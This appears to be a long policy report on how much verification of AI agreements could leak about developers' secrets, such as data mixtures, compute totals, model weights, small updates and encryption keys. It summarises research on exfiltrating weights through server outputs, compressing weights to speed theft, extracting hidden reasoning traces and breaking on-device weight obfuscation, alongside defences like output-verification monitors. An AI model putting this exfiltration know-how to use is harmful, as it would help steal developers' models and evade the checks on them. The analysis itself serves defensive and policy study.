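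Proportions and source lists are worth more together. A rival who learns that a developer gives 12% of its training to category 7 can't use that without knowing what category 7 contains. How the developer sorts text into categories also matters. Chen, Miao and colleagues describe a study in which sorting text by topic instead of by source produced better models with the same mixing method and training budget.

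An inspection can reveal the proportions even if no document leaves the building. Suppose an evaluation environment draws 1,000 training documents at random and reports whether each one is program code. If 30% are, a rival can estimate the share of training documents that are code to within about three percentage points. The 1,000 answers contain only about four useful bits about the mixture, but a rival would want those bits. Reporting a single verdict on the whole batch would avoid this.

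### A thousand worked examples

A small set of examples can change a model considerably. In *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) collected 59,000 questions and selected 1,000 for quality, difficulty and diversity. They paired each with reasoning written by one of Google's Gemini models, and trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on the result. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 26.7% to 50%, and to 56.7% when they also made it reason for longer by adding "Wait" whenever it was about to stop.

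The choice of examples seemed to matter. Training on a random 1,000 led to a score of 36.7%, while training on all 59,000 led to 53.3%. But the exam has only 30 problems, so the selected set led to just four more correct answers than the random one and one fewer than the full set.

*It's Not That Simple* (2025) criticizes the claim that longer reasoning steadily improved the model's results. It finds that the trend came mainly from cutting the reasoning short at the lower settings, and that models without this training show the same trend. The criticism doesn't affect the jump from 26.7% to 50%, but that jump depended on a base model that already knew a lot of mathematics. The examples may mostly have taught it to use what it knew. A rival without a strong base model would gain less from the examples.

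DeepSeek's model of the same size was trained on about 800,000 examples from R1 and other sources, and scored 72.6%. The first thousand examples therefore raised the score by about 23 points, and the other 799,000 raised it by roughly the same amount. This damage curve is rough because the two projects used different examples from different models, but it suggests that early examples are worth far more than later ones.

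The early part of the curve is harder to reach when leaks are measured in bits. One example of 20,000 characters takes 160,000 bits, so a system that releases a few thousand bits can't leak even one in full. But it could leak which examples were selected, since identifying 1,000 questions out of a known 59,000 takes about 7,300 bits, which fits into Dean's kilobyte. A rival with the same pool and a model to write the reasoning could then rebuild the set.

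Customers can collect such examples more easily than inspectors can. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) reports that models trained on another model's reasoning have matched and sometimes surpassed that model at a fraction of the cost. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google no longer show customers the raw reasoning, but researchers have extracted some of it, according to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026). In February 2026, Anthropic accused several competitors of collecting outputs from its reasoning models on a large scale and training on them (*How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, 2026).

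A ban on neuralese would give inspectors a reason to read transcripts of a model's raw reasoning. An inspector who kept 1,000 of them would have as many examples as Muennighoff and colleagues used. The inspector would get no examples if a machine read the transcripts and released only a verdict.

### Where the books came from

Revealing where training data came from can cost a developer a lot of money without helping any rival build a better model. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued Anthropic for downloading books from two pirate libraries, LibGen and PiLiMi. Judge William Alsup held that AI companies may train on books they have bought legally, but that this permission does not cover pirated copies, according to JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026).

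The two sides agreed on terms in August 2025, before any trial on the piracy claims. The US District Court for the Northern District of California approved a settlement of $1.5 billion for 482,460 works, or about $3,000 each before costs and fees (*Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026). The court considered the authors' case over the downloads strong but their success at trial uncertain. According to the notice to authors, a court could award $200 to $150,000 per work, so the theoretical maximum was about $72 billion. Several appeals followed the order, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026).

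A yes or no answer is enough to reveal whether a developer downloaded books from a particular pirate library. If a "yes" would create a 50% chance of a settlement over 100,000 books at $3,000 each, that one answer would cost the developer an expected $150 million. This harm can't be measured by how much a rival would save, because a rival who learns the answer saves nothing on its own training.

This secret arguably deserves less protection than the others, because a leak about piracy exposes a debt the developer may already owe, and authors have a legitimate interest in finding out. In *Bartz*, lawyers established the facts through court procedures, without any verification system. But a developer that fears such a claim has a strong reason to refuse inspections of its training data, even if the inspectors are looking for something else. The *Bartz* settlement doesn't remove that fear, because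 it covers only the listed works and leaves the authors free to sue over later conduct. An answer about a different library could therefore start a new case.

Even the hashes that some agreements would require can reveal whether a developer trained on pirated books. Anyone with the same digital copy of a book can compute its hash and look for a match. If the developer handed over a separate hash for every file, a verifier could check the developer's training data against an entire pirate library. The developer can prevent this by adding a long secret random string to each file before hashing it, and revealing the string only inside the evaluation environment.

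## Compute totals

The training compute of a model is a single number, such as 5 × 10^26 operations. A rival who knows only that it lies between 10^25 and 10^27 needs fewer than six bits of information to place it within a band 10% wide. Laws and proposed treaties often call for developers to declare this number, so it matters how a rival could use it.

### From operations to dollars and days

Models trained with more compute tend to be better, so a total gives a rough idea of how capable a model will be. This is useful mainly before release, because afterward anyone can test the model.

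A total also gives a rough idea of the cost. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, written for the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, use the formula

cost = operations / (peak operations per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that training achieves. The estimate for pretraining (the first phase, in which a model learns to predict text) on Nvidia's H800 chips assumes a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, a utilization of 15% to 35% and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip per hour. A run of 10^26 operations would then cost between $120 million and $560 million. With 100,000 chips at 35% utilization, the run would take about 33 days. A rival who knew the number of chips and the starting date could predict when the run would end.

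The total reveals little about how to build the model. By the 6 × *N* × *D* rule, 10^26 operations could train a model with a trillion active parameters on 17 trillion tokens, or one with 200 billion active parameters on 83 trillion tokens. A rival who can estimate the model's size another way can work out the number of tokens, but not what the text contained or which training method the developer used.

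The total also leaves out most of the cost of finding the recipe. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with only 9.6% going to the final training runs of released models. The shares were 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models, and a compute total doesn't show which experiments worked.

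### What GPT-5's total suggested

A total can reveal more about a developer's strategy, especially when compared with the total for its previous model. OpenAI used to increase training compute about 100-fold with each full generation of GPT. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 broke this pattern and probably used less than GPT-4.5.

Epoch attributes this to OpenAI having moved its effort to post-training, the stages that follow pretraining. Until then, most language models had received 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training. The new reasoning techniques let developers cut pretraining roughly tenfold without losing performance. In Epoch's illustration, a developer that had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could get the same result by cutting pretraining to $20 million and keeping post-training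 at $2 million. Applying the techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have required more time, experiments and data than OpenAI had, and competitors such as Anthropic were ahead in coding.

If a rival had learned in early 2025 that OpenAI's next flagship would use less compute than its last, that one bit would have suggested that OpenAI was getting better returns elsewhere. But the drop also seemed to confirm headlines that scaling was dead, as Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes. Epoch instead expected training compute to start growing again once OpenAI had learned to scale up post-training. A rival who believed the headlines might have cut its own spending by mistake. Leaking separate figures for pretraining and post-training would have been more damaging than leaking the total, because they would have removed much of the ambiguity.

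Epoch counted only the final training run. It thinks the total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5. It is unclear whether a small model's total should include the compute for a larger model that wrote some of its training data. An agreement would have to settle these questions before anyone could compare two declared totals.

### What outsiders already know

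*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies and found that training compute was among the subjects they disclosed least. AI21 Labs published a figure of 6 × 10^23 operations in 2024 but did not publish one in 2025. It also stopped publishing its energy use and carbon emissions, so it may have wanted to avoid criticism as well as keep information from rivals.

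Outsiders therefore have to estimate most totals. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes three methods. If a developer has published the model's size and the amount of training data, Epoch calculates the operations directly. Otherwise it multiplies the number of chips by their speed, the training time and the utilization. If it lacks those figures too, it compares the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute it knows. In Epoch's test on models with known totals, this last method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It doesn't work for reasoning models, which can also raise their scores by thinking longer. Epoch's list of models above 10^25 operations therefore gives no figures for o1, o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, although Epoch considers all three likely to be above that level.

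Epoch classes its estimates as "confident", "likely" or "speculative". In 90% of cases, the true value should be within a factor of 3 of a confident estimate, 10 of a likely one and 31 of a speculative one. Its documentation uses GPT-4 as an example of the speculative class, but in the list of large models the same estimate, 2.1 × 10^25, is labelled only "low-precision".

The wider the range, the more a leaked figure is worth. Suppose a rival wants to match a competitor's training run and has to reserve chips in advance. Its best estimate is 10^26 operations, which would cost $160 million at 35% utilization and $2 per chip-hour. To be 95% sure of having enough, it has to reserve for the top of the range. If the estimate turns out to be exactly right, the leak saves it the difference:

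| Estimate is within a factor of | Bits to find the right 10% band | Reserved without a leak | Saved by a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.5 | $480 million | $320 million |
| 10 | 5.6 | $1.6 billion | $1.4 billion |
| 31 | 6.2 | $5.0 billion | $4.8 billion |

The leak in the last row is worth 15 times as much as the one in the first, although it contains under two bits more information. These sums are too high, because a real rival would find other uses for spare chips or accept a greater risk of falling short.

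The first bits also narrow the range most. A factor of 31 in either direction is a 961-fold range. Each bit that halves the range on a logarithmic scale reduces it to its square root, so one bit leaves a 31-fold range, two leave 5.6-fold, and three leave 2.4-fold.

Outsiders have very little evidence about how much compute was used to train the newest closed models. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, which xAI had released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, so some 2026 models have very likely exceeded that figure. But Epoch doesn't seem to have published an estimate for any closed frontier model released in 2026, and individual commentators' guesses are not reliable enough to replace one.

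Extrapolating the trend is risky. Transformer calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 operations for pretraining if it had continued OpenAI's earlier pattern. Epoch's list gives a rough figure of 6.4 × 10^25 for GPT-4.5, and GPT-5 probably used less. If that figure is right and GPT-5 did use less, a rival who relied on the pattern would have overestimated GPT-5's compute by a factor of more than 15.

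Outsiders know much more about the total compute each company has. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates it for five leading developers, in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. It puts OpenAI at between 1.25 million and 2.19 million at the end of 2025, and Anthropic at between 0.84 million and 1.72 million. For all five, the top of the 90% range is less than three times the bottom, so fewer than four bits of information would place a company within a 10% band.

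OpenAI has disclosed that its computing capacity grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI thinks, based on reported figures, that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and running its models in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024. MiniMax and Z.ai published their spending on research compute when they listed their shares in Hong Kong. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A verification system that leaked only such company-wide totals would do little additional harm.

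### A threshold that moves

Suppose a treaty requires verifying only whether each model's training compute exceeded 10^26 operations. The verdict would reveal at most one bit per model. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B it would reveal nothing new, because Meta has published enough for anyone to calculate the total, about 3.8 × 10^25. For Claude Opus 4, Epoch considers a total between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 probable. The threshold is in the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale, so the verdict would reveal nearly a full bit and narrow the range from fourfold to twofold.

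A fixed threshold reveals less about the leading models as they grow, because everyone soon expects them to exceed it. But it applies to more and more models. Epoch AI projects that tens to hundreds of models will have passed 10^26 operations by 2030.

If the verifier may choose a new threshold after each verdict, it can find the total itself. Suppose it knows that a model used between 10^26 and 10^27 operations, and the true figure is 2 × 10^26. Each time, it picks the middle of the remaining range on a logarithmic scale:

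| Verdict | Threshold (× 10^26) | Answer | Remaining range (× 10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.16 | Below | 1.00 to 3.16 |
| 2 | 1.78 | Above | 1.78 to 3.16 |
| 3 | 2.37 | Below | 1.78 to 2.37 |
| 4 | 2.05 | Below | 1.78 to 2.05 |
| 5 | 1.91 | Above | 1.91 to 2.05 |

Five verdicts narrow a tenfold range to a band about 7% wide. In general, after *n* verdicts, the top of the range is 10^(1/2^*n*) times the bottom.

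The parties to a treaty could have honest reasons to change the threshold, such as lowering it as better algorithms achieve more with less compute. The verifier still gets one answer per model if each new threshold applies only to models trained afterward, but if it also applies to older models, every revision gives the verifier another answer about them.

### What European law already requires

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation. Under Annex XI, this includes the computational resources used for training (such as the number of operations), the training time, and the known or estimated energy consumption. Developers must give the documentation to the European Commission's AI Office and to national authorities on request, but the Act doesn't require them to publish it.

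Under the EU AI Act's *Annex XII*, companies that build products on a model receive information about its architecture and number of parameters but not its training compute. They could still estimate the training compute by combining the number of parameters with a guess at the number of training tokens, so withholding the total protects it only partly.

Article 78 requires the authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information. They may request only data that is strictly necessary, and they must keep it secure and delete it when they no longer need it. They may also share confidential information with regulators outside the EU under suitable confidentiality agreements. These rules restrict how officials handle a figure, but officials can still draw conclusions from it.

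Two thresholds determine which rules apply. The European Commission's *General FAQ* uses 10^23 operations as a guide to whether a model counts as general-purpose. Above 10^25, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and its developer has to notify the Commission. The Act also provides for a public list of models with systemic risk. The regulator can thus obtain the exact total, but the public learns at most whether a model is on the list. A listing doesn't prove that the model exceeded 10^25, because the Commission can also classify smaller models as posing systemic risk on other grounds.

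The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. As of early December, there appears to have been no public case about missing or false compute figures, so it is not yet clear how well the Act's confidentiality rules work in such a dispute.

### Checking a total takes more than the total

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses a limit on training compute as one of its main examples. The size of a training run is sometimes a proxy for a model's risk, and a verifier can check the limit in manageable steps. The verifier locates the chips, excludes data centers too small to matter, and confirms that the others are not carrying out a forbidden run. Cankaya considers compute totals too coarse for many other rules, but their coarseness also makes them fairly safe to declare.

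However, a hostile verifier can't accept the declared number without checking it. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a report from the EU's Joint Research Centre, describes two ways to estimate training compute. One uses the model's parameters, which means inspecting the model's size and the amount of training data. The other uses the hardware, which means inspecting the number of chips and how long they ran.

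Scher and Thiergart suggest that data centers keep a registry of what their chips do. Inspectors would check it, partly by rerunning some of the work in a data center that both sides trust, and confirm that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation. A rival could learn from such a registry when a large run began, how much compute went to post-training and which projects had recently grown.

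Even power meter readings could reveal when a run started and stopped. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes such sensors, among other tools, and calls for their readings to be analyzed confidentially. It warns that verification without adequate safeguards could compromise sensitive information.

A breakdown contains far more information than a total. Stating how a month's compute is divided among ten projects, in steps of 5%, takes about 23 bits, the same as stating a data mixture with ten sources. Twelve monthly breakdowns could contain about 280 bits. Many of those bits would be predictable, but a rival could infer from a sudden increase in one project's share that an experiment had succeeded, and a single bit is enough to reveal that kind of research secret.

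Between states, the compute total alone can matter more. A government that learns of an unexpectedly large training run may speed up its own program or try to disrupt its rival's before the model is finished. Secrecy can be similarly dangerous, because a government that knows nothing may assume the worst. There seems to be no good evidence on which danger is greater.

Delaying a declaration until the model is released would remove most of what a total reveals about capability and timing. Comparing the total with those of earlier models could still expose a change of strategy, but by then the developer would have had months to benefit from it. The delay is practical for reporting rules, but not for a limit on training compute that inspectors must enforce during the run.

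## Model weights

A large model's weights can fill a two-terabyte file, so the few bits that a verification verdict can leak about them are far too few to endanger them. But a leak much smaller than the full file can do damage if it reveals an update to a model that a rival already has, or the keys that encrypt the weights.

### One part in two billion

The model's trillion weights take up two terabytes, or 1.6 × 10^13 bits. Dean counts a leak of one kilobyte as a successful theft of insights. A kilobyte is one two-billionth of the model's size and would hold only 500 weights.

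A rival can do almost nothing with 500 of a model's weights. They only have an effect in combination with the others, and the rival can't simply insert them into its own model, because two networks that start training from different random values end up with different weights, even if they perform equally well.

The rival can't guess the rest either. It would still lack 15,999,999,992,000 bits, and the number of files that fit what it knows has about 4.8 trillion digits. Many of those files would work about as well as the original, which helps a little. But even if one bit for every ten weights were enough to describe a working model, the number of candidates would have 30 billion digits. Searching for the 128-bit password became feasible when about 50 bits were missing, but a rival missing only 50 bits of the weights would already have the model.

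The rival's real alternative is to train its own model, so the replacement cost is the price of training. The run of 10^26 operations in the compute example cost $160 million, an average of eight cents per kilobyte of the file. Adding the rest of the research compute, in the proportion that Denain and Wu estimated for OpenAI, would raise the figure to 83 cents. That is probably too high for the first kilobytes, because they don't give the rival a small working part of the model. By comparison, a 20-bit list of failed research approaches saved a rival $100 million in the earlier example.

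### How far the file shrinks

The two-terabyte figure assumes 16 bits per weight, but a thief may need much less precision. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested how few bits per weight are enough if the thief uses further training to repair the damage from compression. They compressed Qwen2-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion weights, to three sizes. They then trained each version on one billion tokens, about 0.01% of the number used in the original training, and tested it on the multiple-choice exam MMLU.

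| Bits per weight | Share of the original file | MMLU score | Share of the original's lead over random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (original) | 100% | 56.5% | 100% |
| 2.03 | 13% | 55.5% | 97% |
| 1.15 | 7% | 54.9% | 95% |
| 0.58 | 4% | 48.4% | 74% |
| None (random weights) | 0% | 25.6% | 0% |

Models with random weights still scored at the level of guessing after the same extra training, so the knowledge in the repaired models came from the compressed weights.

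The table in effect shows how much damage a leak of weights does at each size, and it shows that "nearly all" is too strong. A rival can get three-quarters of this model's measured knowledge from 4% of the bits, but only if those bits describe the whole model coarsely. Someone who copied the first 4% of the file would have a few parts of the model in full detail and nothing of the rest.

It is unclear whether large models compress as well. When Brown and colleagues compressed the larger Qwen2-7B to about 1.5 bits per weight, its score fell from 70.5% to 48.5%. At three bits it scored 65.5%, no better than with an existing compression method. But they repaired this model with only 50 million tokens, a twentieth as many as they used for the smaller one. Another measurement suggests that size helps. The weights of Llama-3-70B stayed close to their original values down to 0.1 bits per weight,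 which would make the file 160 times smaller. They did not test that version on any benchmark, so its performance is unknown.

For a model with a trillion weights, compression would change the safety margin as follows:

| Bits per weight | File size | One kilobyte is one part in | Time to send at 1,000 bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 TB | 2 billion | 507 years |
| 1.15 | 144 GB | 144 million | 36 years |
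| 0.1 (untested) | 12.5 GB | 12.5 million | 3.2 years |

A one-time leak of a kilobyte is harmless in every row. A kilobyte's proportional share of the $160 million ranges from eight cents to at most $13. A channel that stays open is more worrying. At 1,000 bits per second, roughly the limit that Cankaya considers realistic for ordinary servers, the smallest file would leak in full within the life of an agreement. The model would be old by then. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest runs would use more than 100 times as much compute as when the leak began.

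Developers can't do much to prevent compression. Brown and colleagues tried training a model so that its weights would be harder to compress, but this added only 3% to 10% to the amount of data a thief would need to steal.

### From years to days

A thief who controls an ordinary server may not have to wait years, because it sends out far more data than a verdict system. Brown and colleagues estimated how long it would take to steal a model about the size of GPT-4, which they assume has 1.8 trillion weights, or 2.88 × 10^13 bits. At the upper end of their assumptions, a service that answers only in text could leak 4.8 billion bits a day. The full file would take 6,000 days, and a file compressed 32-fold would take 188. If each user also received one image a day, the full file would take 118 days and the compressed file less than four.

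They also assume that the developer has a 0.1% chance of discovering the theft each day. A thief would then have about a 0.25% chance of going undiscovered for the 6,000 days needed to take the full file through the text service. Compressing the file 32-fold would raise that chance to 83%. But the 0.1% is a guess, and 32-fold compression leaves only half a bit per weight. At that size, the small Qwen model would have lost more than a quarter of its lead over random weights.

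Developers can slow weight theft by checking what their servers send. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) recomputed a model's answers on a separate, trusted machine and looked for deviations. With a 30-billion-parameter model, a thief could then use less than 0.5% of the outgoing data. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model from servers that send one terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one. Compressing the weights 14-fold, as in the 1.15-bit version of the Qwen model, would cut that to about two weeks.

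Rinberg and colleagues point out that if leaking a model takes months or years, the model may no longer be valuable by the time the leak is complete. Limiting the rate of leakage can therefore protect weights even if some leakage continues. Their check also resembles the reruns in Cankaya's design, so a verification system of that kind could make the weights safer.

### What most of a model is worth

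Brown and colleagues assume that an incomplete copy of a model's weights is worth far less than a complete one, but they did not test this. Some evidence comes from research on models that run on customers' devices. The owner of a phone or computer can read the memory of its graphics chip, so developers look for ways to run a model on the device without giving away the weights.

*Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) describes one way to keep weights private. A trusted execution environment, a sealed-off area of the main processor, transforms the weights and passes only the transformed version to the graphics chip. The graphics chip does the heavy multiplication, and the sealed area converts the results back. The paper also breaks one such scheme, called ArrowCloak.

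Other schemes for disguising weights have failed too. *MirageNet* (2026) reports that if a developer disguises only some of the weights, an attacker who finds out which ones can build a high-fidelity copy of the model. In *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026), an attack on BERT-Base, a small, fairly old language model, recovered almost everything the disguise was hiding. A stronger disguise proposed in the same paper held up better, but that result applies only to the attack tested.

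These attackers had access to nearly the whole model, in plain or disguised form. Their success suggests that a rival with most of the weights can often manage without the rest, so the damage from a leak levels off before the whole file is out. We can't infer from these attacks what a rival could do with a billionth of the file.

In a partial leak, a complete component may be worth more than the same number of scattered weights. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) describes recovering all the weights of a billion-parameter model as impractical, but warns that key components can give a competitor an advantage. Brown and colleagues moved attention weights from one layer of a 1.5-billion-parameter model into a smaller model of the same family and needed only tens of training steps to make them useful. Rebuilding the entire model from such layers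 seemed much harder.

Even a single component of a model is too large to leak through verdicts. In a model with a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the one layer that Carlini and colleagues could recover would have about 410 million weights, or 6.6 billion bits at 16 bits each.

### An update of 26 bytes

Developers often improve a finished model by training it further. A rival who has the original model then needs only the update, the difference between the old and new weights. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) showed how small an update can be.

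They started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7.6 billion weights, and trained it on math problems with the reinforcement learning algorithm that DeepSeek used for R1. Their method, TinyLoRA, replaces each weight matrix *W* with

*W* + *U* × *S* × (*v*₁ × *P*₁ + *v*₂ × *P*₂ + …) × *V*ᵀ

The matrices *U*, *S* and *V* describe the patterns that *W* amplifies most, and anyone who has the original model can compute them. *P*₁, *P*₂ and so on are random but fixed, so a computer can reproduce them from a short random seed. Training changes only the numbers *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on, which the layers can share. Thirteen such numbers at 16 bits each take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits.

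With this update, the model solved 91% of the problems in GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. The paper gives two different starting scores, 76% in the text and 88.2% in a table, so the gain could be 15 points or only about three. The gains on harder tests were clearer. The score rose from 64.6% to 74.6% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and from 3.3% to 16% on the 2024 AIME. Across six math tests, larger updates helped less and less:

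| Numbers trained | Size of the update | Average score | Share of the gain from full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 bits | 40.3% | 0% |
| 13 | 208 bits | 50.1% | 66% |
| 196 | 3,136 bits | 53.2% | 87% |
| 100,352 | 1.6 million bits | 54.6% | 96% |
| All 7.6 billion | 1.2 × 10^11 bits | 55.2% | 100% |

The first 208 bits brought two-thirds of the gain, so this damage curve is steeply front-loaded. (The scores in the top and bottom rows come from another team, and differences in testing may explain part of the gap.)

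Such small updates seem to need reinforcement learning. When Morris and colleagues trained the same 13 numbers on worked solutions instead, the GSM8K score rose only from 76% to 83%. They suggest that a model trained on worked solutions is trained to reproduce every detail of the text, including many that don't matter. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per answer, so the model has much less to store.

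### Why frontier updates may be larger

Morris and colleagues suspect that the model already had the knowledge to solve these problems and mainly had to change its style, for example by writing longer answers. If so, a rival could find the update without a leak. Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026), in *How Low Can You Go*, searched for updates of one to four numbers by trying values and counting how many problems the model solved. Across four families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, they needed an average of about 2,000 answers to beat the final score of reinforcement learning, which used 101,000 answers. At $1 per million tokens and at most 1,024 tokens per answer, 2,000 answers would cost about $2.

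The gains in that comparison were only about two points. With up to four numbers, reinforcement learning improved Llama 3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B by at most 1.9 points. Morris and colleagues also found that Llama models needed about ten times as many numbers as Qwen models to do equally well. One possible reason is that the Qwen models had already seen similar problems in their original training.

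Kulkarni and colleagues found that a conventional, much larger update to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model behind the 26-byte result, improved its MATH-500 score by only 2.9 points. But they cut answers off at 1,024 tokens, while Morris and colleagues allowed at least three times as many. If training improves scores by making answers longer, the lower limit would have hidden much of the gain.

Both groups tested only mathematics. Frontier developers also train their models to write software and use tools, and an update that teaches a model something new may have to be much larger. However, larger models needed fewer numbers to get close to the result of full training in the experiments by Morris and colleagues, who speculate that a handful could be enough for many tasks in a model with a trillion weights. Nobody has published a test at that size.

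Someone would have to deliberately train an update to fit in 26 bytes, because a developer's normal training run doesn't produce one that small. The update is also useless without the exact model it modifies, which a closed developer's rivals don't have unless they have stolen it. A leaked update is therefore most dangerous for companies that build products by fine-tuning open models, and for developers whose earlier model a rival has already stolen.

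### How much an ordinary update contains

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning leaves most of a model's weights unchanged, even when it could change them all. Balashov (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models*, also reports that it changes only 5% to 30% of them. But in a model with a trillion weights, even 5% is 50 billion. The new values of those weights would take up 8 × 10^11 bits and their positions about 3 × 10^11 more, so the update would still be a bulk secret.

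Even fewer weights change in a single training step. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of the weights keep the same 16-bit value from one step to the next. This is because the 16-bit format they studied rounds away changes smaller than about 1/256 of the weight. At a typical learning rate of 0.000003, one step is usually too small to alter any weight above about 0.0008. The training software keeps a more precise copy of the weights, where the small changes add up.

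For a model with 7 billion parameters, Miahi and Belilovsky could therefore send the result of one step in 140 megabytes instead of 14 gigabytes. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports a similar saving, about 100-fold. This greatly helps engineers who have to keep many computers synchronized, but 140 megabytes is still about 1.1 billion bits.

A finished update can be compressed much further. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) subtracted the original weights from the trained ones and kept only the strongest pattern of change in each matrix. This preserved about 99% of the reasoning performance in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. For Llama 3 8B, storing one pattern per matrix takes about 3 million numbers, based on Morris and colleagues' figure for updates of the same form. At 16 bits each, that is 48 million bits,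 or six megabytes.

Unlike the 26-byte update, these six megabytes come from an ordinary training run. A verdict system could not leak them, but a hidden channel of 1,000 bits per second could send them in about 13 hours. The same channel would take 507 years to send a full file of a trillion weights.

Balashov reports that the changes in each matrix have nearly full rank, meaning that almost no pattern is missing from them. Both findings can be true, because rank counts every pattern, however weak, while Cai and colleagues measured how much the strongest one contributes to performance.

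### A key worth as much as the file

A rival that has copied an encrypted file of model weights can't use it without the key. A common type of key has only 256 bits, so a leak that small can give the rival all 16 trillion bits of the model.

The damage curve of a key has the same shape as that of the 128-bit password, which an attacker could not feasibly guess with 68 bits missing but could guess within days with 48 missing. The first 188 bits of a 256-bit key could therefore leak without much harm, but leaking the next 20 would expose the model.

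Limiting the rate of leakage doesn't protect an encryption key, because a channel of 1,000 bits per second would send the whole key in about a quarter of a second. This is a good reason for Cankaya's rule that confidential data should never leave the prover's building, even in encrypted form, since a key is useless to a rival who has no copy of the encrypted file. Changing the key after a suspected leak protects only new copies, because the old key still opens any encrypted copy the rival has kept.

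No rule that Cankaya lists requires a verdict about an encryption key, so an honest verdict system does not need to reveal any of the key's bits. The danger is that a device that handles the key could leak it through hidden signals. Developers can limit the damage by encrypting the inspectors' copy of the weights with a key used for nothing else.

Disguising the weights stored on customers' devices works much like encrypting them, since a small secret protects a large file that anyone can read. It turned out to be weaker than encryption because attackers could work out the secret from the file itself.

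### What the weights reveal about the methods

A full copy of the weights is worth more than the training run it replaces, because it also reveals some of the developer's methods. The matrix sizes show the architecture, including the number of layers and experts. A thief can also run the model without the developer's restrictions and train another model on its raw reasoning.

A thief who has the weights from before and after a stage of training can probably tell what kind of training it was. In experiments by Cai and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning and distillation (training on another model's outputs) changed the weights 10 to 100 times as much as reinforcement learning did, and the changes were not concentrated in one pattern per matrix. Weights from consecutive training steps could also reveal the learning rate, which Miahi and Belilovsky found is the main influence on how many weights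 change at each step. The thief would still not learn which experiments failed, because the weights don't record them.

A short answer about the weights can be far more damaging than a short extract from them. Suppose a verifier asks whether the weights changed by more than a certain amount between two saved versions. A "yes" could suggest that the developer trained on another model's outputs when it claimed to have used reinforcement learning. DeepSeek and OpenAI have had a public dispute over a similar question. The answer is one bit and contains no weights, but it does the same kind of harm as a leaked research method.

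### Where the rule holds

The rule holds for the base weights of a closed model. A system that released 3,000 separate yes/no verdicts every day for ten years could leak at most about 11 million bits. Even if all of them described the weights of a trillion-weight model, they would be less than 1/9,000 of the smallest file size estimated from the Llama measurement. The rule needs a correction, though, because a thief may get most of a model's value from a few percent of the original bits. This matters for securing ordinary servers, which send out enough data to leak that much.

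Weights are safe from small leaks only while a rival lacks much more information than the leak would supply. A few hundred bits may be enough to improve an open model or decrypt an encrypted one. A developer therefore has to consider which models and encrypted copies its rivals may already have before treating weights as safe from small leaks.

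## Setting a leakage limit for each kind of secret

### A thousand verdicts a month

Suppose an agreement lets a verifier receive 1,000 yes/no verdicts a month about one developer. Those verdicts can carry at most 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, a month. At that rate, two terabytes of weights would take about 1.3 billion years to leak. Even the smallest compressed version, the untested 12.5-gigabyte file, would take more than eight million years.

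The same 1,000 bits could identify many compact secrets in a single month:

| Secret | Bits |
|---|---|
| Full training configuration | 150 |
| Seven datasets from a catalog of 1,000 | 58 |
| Formula for learning rate and batch size | 50 |
| Data mixture with ten sources | 24 |
| Whether each of 20 research approaches works | 20 |
| Total | 302 |

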